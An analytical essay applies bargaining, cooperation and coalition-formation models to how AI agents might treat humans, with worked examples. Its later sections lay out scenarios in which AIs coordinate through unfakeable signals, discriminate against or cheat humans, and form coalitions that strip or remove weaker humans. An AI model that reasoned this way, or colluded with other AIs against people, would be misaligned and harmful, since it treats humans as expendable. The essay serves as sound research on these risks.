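All of this work is about people or abstract agents, so applying it to humans and AIs is inference. Suppose that AI agents are 90% of bargaining parties and that everyone meets at random. Nine in ten of a human's dealings are then with AIs, while only one in ten of an AI's dealings are with humans. If both change their behaviour equally after each encounter, humans will adapt to AIs nine times as fast as AIs adapt to humans. In a game with demands of 4, 5 and 6, humans would then tend to settle for 4. If an AI changes its behaviour nine times as much as a human does after each encounter, the two groups adapt at the same speed. If it changes even more, AIs come under pressure to settle for less.

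An agent that revises its approach after every negotiation could well adapt quickly. But many AI systems don't learn between updates. When a model stays the same for months, customers find out what it will accept and adjust their demands, because the model won't adjust its own. When the developer next retrains the model, the records of its negotiations will be full of customers who learned to ask for little. A company could cause this deliberately by releasing an aggressive model and refusing to change it.

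Learning from more data is also different from reacting faster. Young proved in 1993 that the group with the longer memory gets better terms in a similar bargaining model, because its members have seen too many deals to be swayed by a few unusual demands. The economist Edoardo Gallo later found the same for groups whose members have more contacts to learn from, both in theory and in an experiment. A platform's agents could draw on shared records of millions of negotiations, while a freelancer may have only her own. She could narrow the gap by pooling records with other freelancers.

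The weaker side might also gain by being hard to recognize. O'Connor's survey describes models by Popa and colleagues in which unfair terms can't last, because people can switch groups and anyone who gets the worse share joins the other side. Unfair terms are also less likely to develop if agents often mistake one group for the other. In Bruner's simulations, a 25% minority stayed at a disadvantage as long as agents identified each other correctly more than 95% of the time. So a human might get better terms by bargaining through an AI agent that doesn't reveal whom it works for, provided its behaviour doesn't give her away.

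### Why defiance can fail to change unequal terms

*Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2024) replaces Young's random experiments with behavior closer to protest, in which people who depart from custom tend to do so in the direction that would benefit their own group. This fits the history of unequal customs better. For example, a Black passenger who sat at the front of a segregated bus in the American South broke the custom deliberately.

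Experiments also support it. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) describe one in a draft of the same paper. People departed from their best choice about 21% of the time when that choice went against the convention they preferred, and about 2% of the time when it agreed with that convention.

In this example, ten platforms deal with twenty freelancers. Under an equal contract, everyone gets 5. Under an unequal one, each platform gets 7 and each freelancer gets 2, so the unequal contract produces less in total. If the two parties to a deal insist on different contracts, both get nothing. The table shows how many members of one group must break with custom before the other group does better by giving in.

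| Change | Freelancers needed | Platforms needed |
|---|---|---|
| From unequal to equal terms | 12 of 20 | 3 of 10 |
| From equal to unequal terms | 9 of 20 | 8 of 10 |

If people deviate at random, at least three platforms must deviate to end the unequal contract, and at least eight to end the equal one. The equal contract therefore lasts, as Young would predict. But this result depends on platforms offering freelancers more than they have to. If nobody deviates against the interest of their own group, it takes twelve freelancers to move to equal terms and eight platforms to move back, so the unequal contract lasts.

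Twelve of the twenty freelancers is a smaller share than eight of the ten platforms, but twelve freelancers are much less likely to defy custom at the same time by chance. If each member of either group defies custom 10% of the time, eight platforms will do so together about six times as often as twelve freelancers.

Hwang and colleagues prove that when the equal contract is risk-dominant, as it is here, the unequal one prevails in the long run only if deviations are deliberate enough and the subordinate group is large enough. If deviations were entirely deliberate, the freelancers in this example would have to outnumber the platforms by more than about 22% for the unequal contract to prevail. With ten of each, it would take only six freelancers to bring in equal terms, and those terms would last. In the model, a group whose members seldom dare to defy custom is in the same position as a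 larger group.

The published paper extends the result to networks where the subordinate group deals mostly locally while the elite deals more widely. It also applies the model to wages and finds that an unequal wage set by powerful employers can persist even when individual workers defy it.

This is compatible with the Red King effect, which penalizes the smaller group, because the two arguments concern different stages. A minority is at a disadvantage while a custom is forming because its members adapt too readily. Once a custom exists, a large group has more trouble replacing it because many people have to act together.

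Humans could suffer from both. If a million AI agents run the same model, humans meet them as often as they would meet a million different agents. But a single update changes them all, so they may count as only one when it comes to how many must change before new terms take hold. Humans could therefore be a minority when the terms form, and too large a group to coordinate easily when they try to improve them.

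But the model assumes that people defy custom independently, and people with a shared grievance often organize. Twelve freelancers in a union can agree to defy it together instead of waiting for chance. Their AI assistants might help too, since a widely used assistant could turn down poor offers for all its users on the same day, provided it works for them rather than for the platforms.

### When the weaker side can walk away

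In these models, a party's bargaining power comes mainly from its fallback, which is what it gets if the deal fails. Suppose the freelancer could earn 3 elsewhere. Against an even mixture of demands for 4, 5 and 6, asking for 4 still earns her 4, but asking for 5 now earns 4.33 on average and asking for 6 earns 4, so she no longer has a reason to start with the low demand. Her best opening demand is 5 if her fallback is between 2 and 4, and 6 if it is above 4. Savings or a second buyer could provide this fallback.

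One person's good fallback can also help members of the same group who don't have one. LaCroix and O'Connor (2022), in *Power by Association*, simulated two groups of five in which one member of one group had a better fallback than everyone else. That member's whole group became more likely to get the larger share. Those who had dealt with the powerful member learned to ask for less, and then asked for less from the rest of her group.

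In the same way, a few humans with excellent alternatives could improve the terms that AIs offer to all humans. Much would depend on how far the AIs generalize from one human to another. When LaCroix and O'Connor let agents keep a separate record for each partner, the less powerful members of the group still benefited, because agents relied on their general experience when dealing with newcomers. When each agent had one fixed partner from the start, only the powerful members gained. An AI agent with a detailed profile of every customer could tell which ones are able to refuse a bad offer, and it would have little reason to offer the others good terms.

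Bargaining power can also lead to more bargaining power. O'Connor's survey describes a model in which a group that gets good terms now has a better fallback later, and one group always ended up with a lasting advantage. If AI agents or their owners invest their gains in becoming less dependent on human workers, those workers' terms will get steadily worse unless their fallbacks improve too.

In the most hopeful of these models, the weak can choose whom they deal with. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) simulates agents of different strength who compete for resources. Each can fight or yield. They can avoid fights by following a convention, for example that hosts yield to visitors, which gives everyone a turn at the larger share. If both fight, the stronger one wins a prize. If this prize is at least as large as what an agent gets by yielding to a fighter, the strongest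 agent has no reason to yield to anyone.

When agents met at random and the prize was large, the convention collapsed. The stronger half of the agents always fought and the weaker half always yielded. When agents could learn whom to visit, they avoided the bullies, and the convention survived among most agents, with at most around 20% becoming bullies. Weaker agents earned more than stronger ones because they received more visitors. In a version where an agent's strength depended on its past earnings, the bullies lost their strength after others began to avoid them.

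The weak agents never had to agree on a boycott, because each learned from its own bad experiences. That makes this protection easier to get than the joint defiance that twelve freelancers need. But the agents in the model could choose only whom they visited, not who visited them. They also always had somebody else to visit, and the strong agents never joined forces to shut them out. A freelancer who can choose among several independent platforms is in much the same position. If the platforms all use the same AI model to bargain, though, she may leave one and get the same offer from the next.

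## Does cooperation inside a group come at outsiders' expense?

The bullies that weaker agents learned to avoid never cooperated with one another. Strong agents that do cooperate could be much worse for everyone else, in three different ways. If the delivery agents become a smooth team, they may be indifferent to the residents and use the street because it is quick. They may refuse to help, leaving a van across somebody's drive when moving it would take a minute. Or they may do active harm, going out of their way to block the drives of residents who complained.

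Agents can hurt bystanders just by being indifferent to them, and cooperation among the agents can make the harm worse. If half of the agents go to the street and half to the depot, half of all handovers fail and the residents average −0.5 a round. Once the agents learn to coordinate, the residents get −6 if all the agents settle on the street and 4 if they all settle on the depot.

Evolutionary models of cooperation mostly deal with refusal to cooperate with outsiders and active harm to them, because the outsiders belong to another group and play the same game. Refusal is by far the more common result. Active harm emerges only in models where groups can gain by fighting.

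### Help for those with the same mark

A tag is a visible mark, such as an accent or a style of hat, that need not be related to how its bearer behaves. In *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001) gave each of 100 simulated agents a tolerance and a tag, which was a number between 0 and 1. An agent helped another only if their tags differed by no more than its own tolerance. Helping lowered the donor's score by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Each agent had three chances per generation to help a randomly chosen partner. It then compared its score with another agent's and, if the other had done better, copied that agent's tag and tolerance. Tags and tolerances also changed at random occasionally.

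The agents helped in 73.6% of encounters, although they remembered nothing about one another. But their average tolerance was only 0.019, so a typical agent would help partners across less than 4% of the range of tags. Help was common because most of the population had come to carry nearly the same tag.

Even the majority could die out. Now and then an agent appeared whose tag was close enough to get the majority's help but whose tolerance was too low for it to help them back. It prospered, others copied it, and the old majority disappeared. Cooperation also depended on agents having frequent chances to help and losing little by helping. With two chances per generation instead of three, agents helped in only 4.3% of encounters, and when helping took 0.6 from the donor instead of 0.1, they helped in 2.2%.

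Agents in this model can't harm each other, so the worst that can happen to an outsider is being refused help. Agents with the same tag must help each other, because tolerance can't fall below zero. We therefore can't use the model to learn whether groups with a shared tag would survive agents that help nobody.

Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod included such agents in a 2006 model. The agents live on a 50-by-50 grid, and each carries one of four tags. Each agent has one rule for whether to cooperate with neighbours that share its tag and another for neighbours that don't, which makes four possible strategies. The table shows each strategy's average share over the last 100 of 2,000 rounds.

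| Strategy | Towards its own tag | Towards other tags | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | helps | refuses | 75% |
| Humanitarian | helps | helps | 15% |
| Selfish | refuses | refuses | 8% |
| Traitorous | refuses | helps | 2% |

An agent starts each round with a 12% chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbour lowers that chance by one percentage point and raises the neighbour's by three. Offspring are usually exact copies of the parent, and they need an empty cell next to it.

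Humanitarians do well at first, because agents surrounded by their own relatives have no outsiders to refuse help to. In 16 of 50 later runs of the model, humanitarians held a clear lead for a while. They run into trouble after about 300 rounds, when the grid fills up and clusters with different tags meet. An agent on such a border might have two helpful neighbours with its own tag and two foreign neighbours. Its chance of reproducing, if there is room, is as follows.

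| Border agent | Both foreigners are humanitarian | Both foreigners are ethnocentric |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | 20% | 14% |
| Ethnocentric | 22% | 16% |

The ethnocentric agent does better whichever kind of foreigner it faces, but two humanitarian clusters would both do better than two ethnocentric ones. Likewise, a grid with only humanitarians supported about 1,707 agents, compared with 1,615 for a grid with only ethnocentrics.

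When the experimenters removed the ethnocentric strategy, humanitarians made up more than four fifths of the population. So agents that help everyone can compete with cheats, but they lose to ethnocentric agents, which accept their help and give help only to their own kind.

The ethnocentric agents never attack anyone, but they refuse to help foreigners. Foreigners then lose territory because all agents' offspring compete for the same cells, so this harm comes from the shortage of space. Refusing also has no consequences for an agent in this model, because other agents don't remember it and humanitarian foreigners go on helping the agents that refused them.

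### A signal that only members know

In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), Arthur Robson described a subtler way for a group to form, which economists call the secret handshake. Suppose a population has settled on a poor convention when a better one exists. A few newcomers carry a signal that nobody else uses. They follow the better convention with anyone who shows the signal and the old one with everybody else.

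In the delivery game, a handshake signal could undo a convention that protects the residents. A hundred freely mixing agents needed 42 simultaneous deviations to move from the depot to the street, but two agents that share a signal are enough to start the move. Agents that show each other the signal meet in the street and earn 7 each, and they meet everyone else at the depot and earn 5. If they are 1% of a large population, they average 5.02 while the others get 5. The advantage is tiny, but they never earn less than the others and their lead grows as they spread, so the 5/12 boundary no longer protects the residents.

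The ordinary agents lose nothing by this, because the newcomers still follow the old custom with them. The residents lose 10 every time two newcomers meet, although nobody has refused them anything or wished them harm.

A handshake can also help bystanders. Agents might prefer to meet in the depot for the residents' sake but be stuck meeting in the street. Two that recognized each other could move to the depot together straight away and keep meeting the rest in the street. A handshake makes it easier for agents to do what they already prefer, which is good for bystanders only if the agents care about them or somebody charges for the harm.

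Cooperating only with those who give a shared signal works less well when members are tempted to cheat one another. Wiseman and Yilankaya explain in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* that, in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, signallers who cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else can invade a population of defectors. But *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) describes how this cooperation collapses when signalling slightly reduces a player's payoff. Fakers who give the signal and then defect take over, and plain defectors then replace them because they avoid the loss from signalling, which returns the population to its original state.

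An agent in the delivery game gains nothing by faking the signal, because if it gives the signal and then drives to the depot, it meets nobody. Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, found a similar contrast in a model where sending a signal reduces an agent's payoff. Cooperation was only partial in the prisoner's dilemma but nearly complete in the stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to join a shared effort if the other does. AIs that could inspect each other's minds, as Soares and Yudkowsky expect, might have a signal that nobody can fake, which could then support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma too.

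According to *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), the newcomers can fail if the existing population already uses every available signal, or if it responds to the newcomers in a way that leaves them worse off. Suppose the depot agents refuse to deal with anyone who gives an unfamiliar signal. The newcomers then earn 7 from one another, the depot agents earn 5 from one another, and neither group earns anything from the other. The newcomers spread only if they start with more than 5/12 of the population, the same threshold as before. But an agent that refuses loses a handover worth 5, so selfish agents would rather leave the refusing to others, and a developer or a regulator might have to require them to refuse.

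### What makes hostility pay

Parochial altruism means making sacrifices for one's own group while being hostile to other groups. It seems disadvantageous, since the agent gives something up to help its group and also loses the benefits of dealing with outsiders. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) asked how it could have evolved among early humans.

In one simulation, an altruist gives up a payoff of 0.01 to produce 0.02 for its group of 26 members, so it gets back less than 0.001. Agents are also either tolerant or parochial. When two groups meet peacefully, a tolerant member can gain up to 0.026 from the other group's tolerant members, while a parochial member gains nothing. Selection within a group therefore works against both altruism and parochialism.

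*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* lists the steps of Choi and Bowles's simulation. All the agents begin as tolerant non-altruists. Twenty groups meet in pairs, and meetings with more parochial members are more likely to turn hostile. Parochial altruists do the fighting, and the probability that a hostile meeting leads to war is the difference between the two groups' shares of them. If the shares are 60% and 40%, war breaks out in 20% of hostile meetings. The stronger group wins 60% of those wars, and the rest are draws. Fighters on both sides have a 14% chance of dying. After a victory, the winners also kill half of the surviving losers, and the winners' children replace the dead.

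Over the long run, the population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of agents are parochial altruists and 24% of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds of agents are parochial altruists, three quarters of meetings are hostile, and war kills 3.6% of the population each generation. The population can switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

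Choi and Bowles assume that the winners of a war take over the losers' territory. This makes hostility advantageous, so outsiders in their model suffer active harm. Without conquest, both altruism and parochialism die out, but this is partly because of how they set up the model. They kept group sizes fixed except for conquest, so a generous group couldn't grow any other way. They also left out another way for altruism to spread, in which successful groups send out more emigrants, because they wanted to isolate the effect of war. Their result shows that war can sustain generosity inside a group, but not that generosity needs war. The tag models produced plenty of cooperation without it.

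More migration and larger groups both reduced the fighting, because they made the groups more alike. As war became deadlier for the fighters, the share of agents killed in war rose at first, and fell only when so many fighters died that few were left to start another. Making war more dangerous for those who choose it therefore does not reliably keep the peace unless the danger is very high.

Choi and Bowles add that nobody has found the genes in their model, and that teaching can redirect or override human parochialism. The second point probably matters more for AI agents, because people train them.

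### Who keeps the reputations

In the grid model, refusing a foreigner had no consequences because nobody remembered it. Indirect reciprocity changes that by giving each agent a reputation to protect. Suppose helping takes 1 from the donor and gives the recipient 3. A donor that refuses someone in good standing saves 1. But if onlookers then rate the donor as bad, the next agent that could have helped it will refuse, and the donor misses out on 3. This lets strangers cooperate even if they will never meet again.

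Whether group members also help outsiders depends on who does the rating. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) models very large groups whose members know each other's personal reputations but judge every outsider by a single reputation for the outsider's whole group. Psychologists have found that people tend to lump outsiders together like this.

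One member's behaviour can't noticeably change the reputation of a very large group, so if an agent refuses to help a foreigner, other foreigners won't treat it any worse than they treat the rest of its group. Only its own group's opinion can make it help foreigners. If the group thinks less of members who refuse to help respectable foreigners, members will help those foreigners. If the group applies a double standard and excuses such refusals, members will help only one another, which is in-group favouritism.

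Masuda searched all 4,096 combinations of three rules: one for rating how members treat insiders, one for rating how they treat outsiders, and one that outsiders use to rate the group. Some combinations made favouritism stable and others made full cooperation stable, but none did both. When everyone had to use the same rule for all three judgements, only full cooperation was stable. Among these models, this result is the most hopeful for outsiders because it depends on agents applying one rule consistently rather than on their liking outsiders.

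But outsiders need something to withhold. Suppose 30% of an agent's dealings are with foreigners, and help again takes 1 from the giver and gives 3 to the recipient. In a fully cooperative world, an agent gains an average of 2 per round, in which it gives help once and receives it once. If its whole group stops helping foreigners and the foreigners don't respond, the average rises to 2.3. If the foreigners stop helping in return, it falls to 1.4. Masuda notes that a group that favours its own members may take over a cooperative population if foreigners rate groups as good regardless of how those groups behave.

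A fair rule can also produce favouritism when groups don't share information with each other. In *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, Nakamura and Masuda (2012) let members share their opinions within each group but not between groups. Favouritism emerged even though no agent preferred its own group. It was especially strong under stern judging, a rule that counts helping a recipient with a bad reputation as bad.

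Suppose two groups use stern judging and occasionally make a mistake in rating someone. When a member acts on its group's opinion of a recipient, its group approves, but the other group approves only if it shares that opinion. Each mistake makes the groups disagree about one agent, and then about those who helped or refused to help it. In the long run, each group thinks well of nearly all its own members but only half of the other group's. This eventually happens even if mistakes are very rare and no one is prejudiced.

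Prejudice can also evolve. In Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018), *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, each of 100 agents discounts an outsider's reputation by a fraction called its level of prejudice. Suppose an agent has a reputation of 3 and helps only those whose reputation is at least as good. It would help an outsider with a reputation of 4 if it had no prejudice, but at a prejudice of one half it counts the 4 as 2 and refuses, and its group considers the refusal justified.

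Every agent started without prejudice, but in a run with five equal subpopulations, both prejudice and cooperation inside the groups had spread within 10,000 generations. Prejudiced agents were less likely to help someone who would never help them. Once there were enough prejudiced agents, the unprejudiced were giving to outsiders and getting little back. So the double standard in Masuda's model can arise without anyone imposing it. The harm to outsiders is again that they are refused help, since agents in this model can only donate or decline.

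Whitaker and colleagues also found that when agents copied successful strategies from the whole population instead of from their own group, cooperation rose and prejudice fell. When agents dealt more within their own groups, both cooperation and prejudice rose. The researchers point out that such simple agents can become prejudiced without sophisticated thinking, so future autonomous machines might too.

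### Where humans and AIs stand

Experimenters have begun to measure favouritism among LLM agents. Researchers built the models above with people and other animals in mind, so applying them to humans and AIs is inference. With that caveat, cooperation seems most likely to include outsiders when helping them brings something in return, when everyone can see how outsiders fare, when agents judge all conduct by the same standard, and when there is nothing to gain by fighting.

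AIs will easily tell humans from AIs, so the conditions for favouritism are present. The boundary may also be harder to cross than in the tag models, where an outsider can join the majority by copying its tag. Humans can't do that. Their closest alternative is to have an AI agent deal on their behalf, which helps only people who have one.

Humans still have a good deal to offer in return, but that may not last. In the example with 30% of dealings across groups, suppose AIs' help to one another is still worth 3 but human help is now worth only 0.5, while helping a human still takes 1 from the helper. An AI population that cooperates with everyone then averages 1.25, and one that ignores humans averages 1.4. Reputation can no longer protect humans through the threat of withheld help once a human's help is worth less to an AI than helping a human takes from it. Humans could still be useful at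 that point, and some kinds of work could reach it long before others. But if helping a human takes almost nothing, even a little human help would be enough to make cooperation worthwhile for AIs.

Visible reputations could help or harm outsiders. Agents can keep far better records than villagers who rely on gossip, but those records may show only what other agents reported. If AIs and humans rate conduct in separate systems, their opinions could diverge, as two sets of opinions did in Nakamura and Masuda's model. People already judge artificial agents mainly by their actions and humans by their intentions, according to research that Pires and Santos cite. Pires and Santos also assume that all copies of an artificial agent share one opinion of each person. A mistake that harmed one customer's reputation would then do so with every copy at once, though a single correction would also fix it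 everywhere if she had a way to get one.

A developer can do more about the double standard. Training could penalize an agent equally for cheating a human and for cheating another AI, which Masuda's result suggests would help. It could also draw its examples of success from dealings with both humans and AIs, an approach supported by Whitaker and colleagues' result. Neither practice would last if competing developers gained by dropping it and nobody stopped them.

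The argument that AI agents would actively harm outsiders is weaker at present. These agents don't take over territory by killing its occupants. They do compete for computing power, but developers and customers mostly decide who gets it. Military agents, or any agents able to seize hardware, could come closer to Choi and Bowles's model. In that model, war breaks out between unequal groups rather than evenly matched ones. If the same held for such agents, a large gap in strength between AIs and humans would be dangerous, provided the AIs also had something to gain.

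The delivery agents don't rely on the residents for help, so the residents can't withhold it. Reputation would protect the residents only if the agents rated one another lower for using the street, and someone would first have to tell the agents that the residents mind.

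## Would excluding humans endanger the weaker AIs?

AI agents might protect humans who have nothing to offer or withhold if each agent fears it would be excluded next. Grace's account of law relies partly on this fear, and so does Barnett's argument about growing old. Game theorists who study coalitions have worked out when the fear is justified, and often it isn't.

### Three rivals who need one another

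"Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies" (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models politics in which nothing restrains the powerful except one another. Dutta and Vohra (2017) restate the model in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*. Each party has a fixed amount of power. In the simplest version, any group with more than half of the total can remove everyone else and take all the resources, which its members divide in proportion to their power. Those removed play no further part. Any group with more than half of the remaining power can then remove the other winners in the same way.

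A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group inside it is both self-enforcing and strong enough to remove the rest. A single party is always self-enforcing. If two parties have unequal power, the stronger one has more than half of their combined power and will remove the weaker, so a coalition of the two is never self-enforcing.

Suppose three AIs have powers of 3, 4 and 5. None has more than half of the total power of 12, so none can rule alone. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove its partner. The weaker AI in any pair therefore refuses to join a plot, and all three stay.

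If humans with a power of 0.1 are added, the three AIs hold 12 of the 12.1 units. The AIs are already self-enforcing without the humans, so they can remove the humans and stop there. The AI with a power of 3 is then the weakest party left, but it is in no more danger than before, because it is protected by the balance among the AIs, and the humans were never part of that balance.

So stripping the weakest party doesn't always put the next weakest at risk. But the three AIs gain very little by stripping the humans, who had less than 1% of the resources. The model also assumes that the AIs lose nothing by removing them. Even slight damage in the fight, or slight concern for humans, could outweigh such a small gain. The gain is small only because the model gives each party resources in proportion to its power. If humans still owned half the economy when their power had fallen this low, the AIs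 would have far more to gain.

### When the weakest party tips the balance

The result changes if the humans have a power of 1.5 and the AIs have 3, 4 and 8. The strongest AI then has slightly less than half of the 16.5 units, so the humans and the two weaker AIs, with 8.5 between them, can remove it. Their coalition is also self-enforcing. The AI with 4 has less than half of the 8.5, so it cannot rule alone. Any two of the three could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then rule alone, so the weaker would not agree to it.

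Excluding humans would endanger the two weaker AIs here, so they have a selfish reason to prevent it. Their combined power is only 7, which isn't enough to hold off the strongest AI without the humans. If the humans' power were 0.9, the strongest AI would have more than half of the total and could remove everyone else at once.

The same method gives the outcome for other combinations.

| Powers of the AIs | Power of the humans | Parties that remain |
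|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 0.1 | all three AIs |
| 3, 4, 5 | 1.1 | the humans and the AIs with 3 and 4 |
| 3, 4, 8 | 0.9 | the AI with 8 |
| 3, 4, 8 | 1.5 | the humans and the AIs with 3 and 4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 8 | 1.5 | everyone |

In the second row, humans with a power of 1.1 survive and the strongest AI does not. The AI with a power of 4 would get a third of the resources in a coalition of the three AIs, but about half in a coalition with the humans and the AI with a power of 3, because weaker allies take smaller shares.

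In the last row, the strongest AI is the one that needs the humans. If the four AIs removed them, the three weaker AIs would have 9 of the remaining 17 units and could then remove the strongest. The strongest AI therefore refuses to take part, and the other three can't outweigh it and the humans together.

In each of these examples, the humans' fate changes when their power passes 1. They can therefore lose everything through a small loss of power, and some AIs would benefit from causing it. An AI with a power of 8 that could reduce the humans from 1.5 to 0.9 would rule alone. Its weaker rivals should want to help the humans keep up, but the model treats power as fixed, so we can't use it to predict whether they would do so in time. If all three AIs doubled their power while the humans stayed at 1.5, the strongest would have 16 against 15.5 for everyone else combined.

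Being a useful ally may not be enough either. Dutta and Vohra discuss four parties with powers of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Three groups of three are self-enforcing and strong enough to take over, and one of them leaves out the weakest party. That group can form if everyone expects it to. Acemoglu and his colleagues predict that the parties with 2, 4 and 6 will rule instead, because their group has the least total power of the three and so gives each member the largest share. But that prediction holds only if the parties with 4 and 6 can back out of the plan that excludes the weakest party and approach it instead. If AIs can agree on a plan in seconds, humans may hear of it too late to make an offer.

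### Trust among the strong

All this protection depends on the stronger AIs being unable to trust one another. Requiring more than a simple majority for removal, as the general version of the model allows, can let them do so and make the weakest AI less safe. Suppose it takes more than 60% of a group's power to remove the rest. The AIs with 4 and 5 can then form a safe pair, because the stronger of them has only 56% of their combined power. Together they have 75% of the total, so they remove the AI with 3.

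Binding promises would do the same. Under the original majority rule, the AI with 4 refuses to join the AI with 5 because it expects betrayal. Soares and Yudkowsky think AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds. If the AI with 4 could confirm this way that its partner would never betray an ally, the two could remove the third AI and raise their shares from 33% and 42% to 44% and 56%. Greater trust usually benefits the AIs that share it, but it removes one of their selfish reasons to protect anyone weaker.

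### When robbery makes the robber stronger

In the model by Acemoglu and his colleagues, taking from others doesn't change a party's power. In *Pillage and property* (Jordan 2006), a group can always rob a less powerful group without losing anything itself. One version equates power with wealth, so each robbery makes the robbers more dangerous.

With three parties, Jordan finds three kinds of lasting division:

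- One party has everything, and nobody has the means to rob it.
- Two parties have half each, and neither is stronger than the other.
- One party has half and the other two have a quarter each.

The third kind depends on foresight. The richest party, which holds half the total, could rob one of the other two of its quarter and then take the last quarter too. If the remaining party foresees this, it joins the victim at once, even if neither cares about the other. Their combined half equals the robber's, so the robbery fails.

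An equal division among three parties does not last, because two of them can rob the third and split the proceeds evenly. Each robber then has half, and since they are evenly matched, neither has anything to fear from the other. The victim therefore cannot argue that the robbery sets a precedent that endangers either of them.

With more parties, the divisions of wealth that last are those in which everyone has nothing or a fraction made by repeated halving. For instance, one AI could have half the wealth, another a quarter, and a third AI and the humans an eighth each. If the second AI robbed the humans, it would have three eighths and could then take the third AI's eighth to match the richest. The third AI should therefore defend the humans, and their combined quarter is just enough to hold off the second AI. In this model even a tiny holding can last, whereas humans with a power of 0.1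 were doomed in the example with fixed powers.

Which model fits better depends on what AIs could take from humans. If the most valuable things to take are data centers and electricity, an AI that takes them becomes more powerful, and other AIs have reason to object. But if an AI's power comes mostly from its ability, taking a human's house would barely change the balance of power among AIs.

However, a small change in wealth can upset Jordan's divisions. If the richest of three parties started with 52%, the other two could not stop it from robbing them, but if it started with 48%, they could rob it and take half each. Jordan proves that only finitely many divisions can belong to a stable set, so most ways of dividing wealth won't last. Real property does not change hands every time the balance shifts slightly, because fighting is risky and destroys things. The model is therefore more useful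 for showing who has a reason to defend whom than for predicting how much each will own.

Third parties must also be able to intervene. Dutta and Vohra analyze a version in which a party that is neither robbing nor being robbed cannot affect whether a robbery succeeds. If the parties look ahead, the farsighted stable set contains only divisions where one party has everything or two have half each. A division into one half and two quarters is unstable because the richest party can attack the other two one at a time. To defend humans, a weaker AI would need to learn of the attack early and have some way to help.

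In Dutta and Vohra's example with four equally rich parties, the outcome again depends on distrust. Two of them could rob the other two, one after the other, and finish with half of the wealth each. But after the first robbery, either partner could secretly rob the next victim alone, become the richer of the two, and then take everything. If the partners can't rule this out, neither will start, and all four keep their quarter. If they can commit to robbing together and dividing the gains equally, the other two lose everything.

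### What if agents don't look ahead?

These coalition models assume foresight, unlike the evolutionary models in earlier sections, where agents repeat or copy whatever has worked. Each party must work out what would follow a robbery or a purge, and all of them must expect the same thing.

Agents that learned only from their latest payoff would behave very differently. Among the AIs with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the two strongest would find that removing the weakest increased their shares. The AI with 5 would then find that removing the AI with 4 increased its share again. Fear of being removed next would not lead the AI with 4 to protect the weakest unless it anticipated its own removal, and it could not use what it learned from being removed because it would have no later rounds.

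Agents could still learn from what happened to others. If the same model runs in thousands of separate groups, its developer or shared records might reveal that the weaker partner in a purge is usually removed next. A capable agent might also work this out without seeing it happen. But an agent that reasons well enough to fear betrayal can also recognize when it is safe. The AIs that removed the humans with a power of 0.1 were safe to do so, and they had to look ahead to know it. Agents with a cruder rule, such as fearing any precedent for exclusion, would have treated the humans better.

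Neither model covers the slower danger Barnett has in mind, in which an AI with a power of 5 today has only 0.1 in ten years because newer AIs have overtaken it.

### The price of telling humans apart

AIs might also apply the same rule to humans as to one another because telling humans from AIs would be too much trouble. *Competing Conventions with Costly Information Acquisition* (Rozzi, 2021) studies two groups whose members meet at random and want to coordinate, but prefer different conventions. Before choosing, a player can give up some of its payoff to learn which group its partner belongs to. A player that doesn't has to treat everyone alike. As in most evolutionary models, players need no foresight because they respond only to what others are currently doing.

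When learning takes little effort, the members of each group use their favourite convention among themselves. In mixed encounters, everyone uses the favourite of the group that is large enough or has the stronger preference. Only the other group's members need to get information, because they are the ones who switch. When learning takes too much effort, nobody does it. Either the whole population then uses one group's favourite, or each group keeps its own and mixed encounters fail.

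An earlier version, *Competing Conventions with Costly Acquisition of Information* (Rozzi 2021), gives a numerical example in which one group is twice as large as the other. The larger group's members get 15 from a match on their favourite convention and 3 from a match on the alternative. The smaller group's members get 10 from their favourite and 8 from the larger group's. If the smaller group's members can identify each other without giving up much of their payoff, they keep their own convention among themselves and earn 10 from those matches. Each meets another member about a third of the time, so it would give up at most about 3.3 per encounter to identify others. If identification would reduce their payoff enough, the larger group's convention takes over everywhere, and members of the smaller group earn 8 even when they deal with one another.

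A single rule for everybody is therefore not necessarily good for the minority. If AIs came to outnumber humans, the shared rule might suit parties that can read a contract in a second and never need to sleep.

A smaller group's convention can still prevail if its members prefer it strongly enough. In another of Rozzi's examples, members of a group of five get 15 from their favourite convention and only 3 from the one preferred by a group of ten. Members of the larger group get 10 from their own favourite and 8 from the other. If information is free, the smaller group's favourite prevails in mixed encounters because its members have so little reason to abandon it. Humans might likewise keep a convention that matters a lot to them and very little to AIs.

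The players in Rozzi's model choose between ways of coordinating, so applying it to fraud or theft is inference, but the arithmetic is similar. Suppose 10% of an AI's deals are with humans. It would gain 3 by cheating a human but lose 20 by cheating another AI, which would retaliate. If it can't tell them apart, it does best to be honest with everyone. If it can, it gains an average of 0.3 per deal by cheating only the humans, so identifying them is worth up to 0.3 per deal. If humans were only 1% of its partners, identifying them would be worth at most 0.03. Being rare therefore gives humans some protection, because few AIs would bother to identify them.

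In live dealings, an AI could probably tell humans from other AIs easily. A person without help can't summarize a thousand pages in ten seconds, so an agent that wanted to single out humans could set a task like that and cheat whoever failed. A few AIs pretending to be human, by replying slowly or making spelling mistakes, might get cheated too, but most AIs would pass. Today's language-model agents are sometimes unsure whether a partner is human, but that may be because nobody has given them a reason to check.

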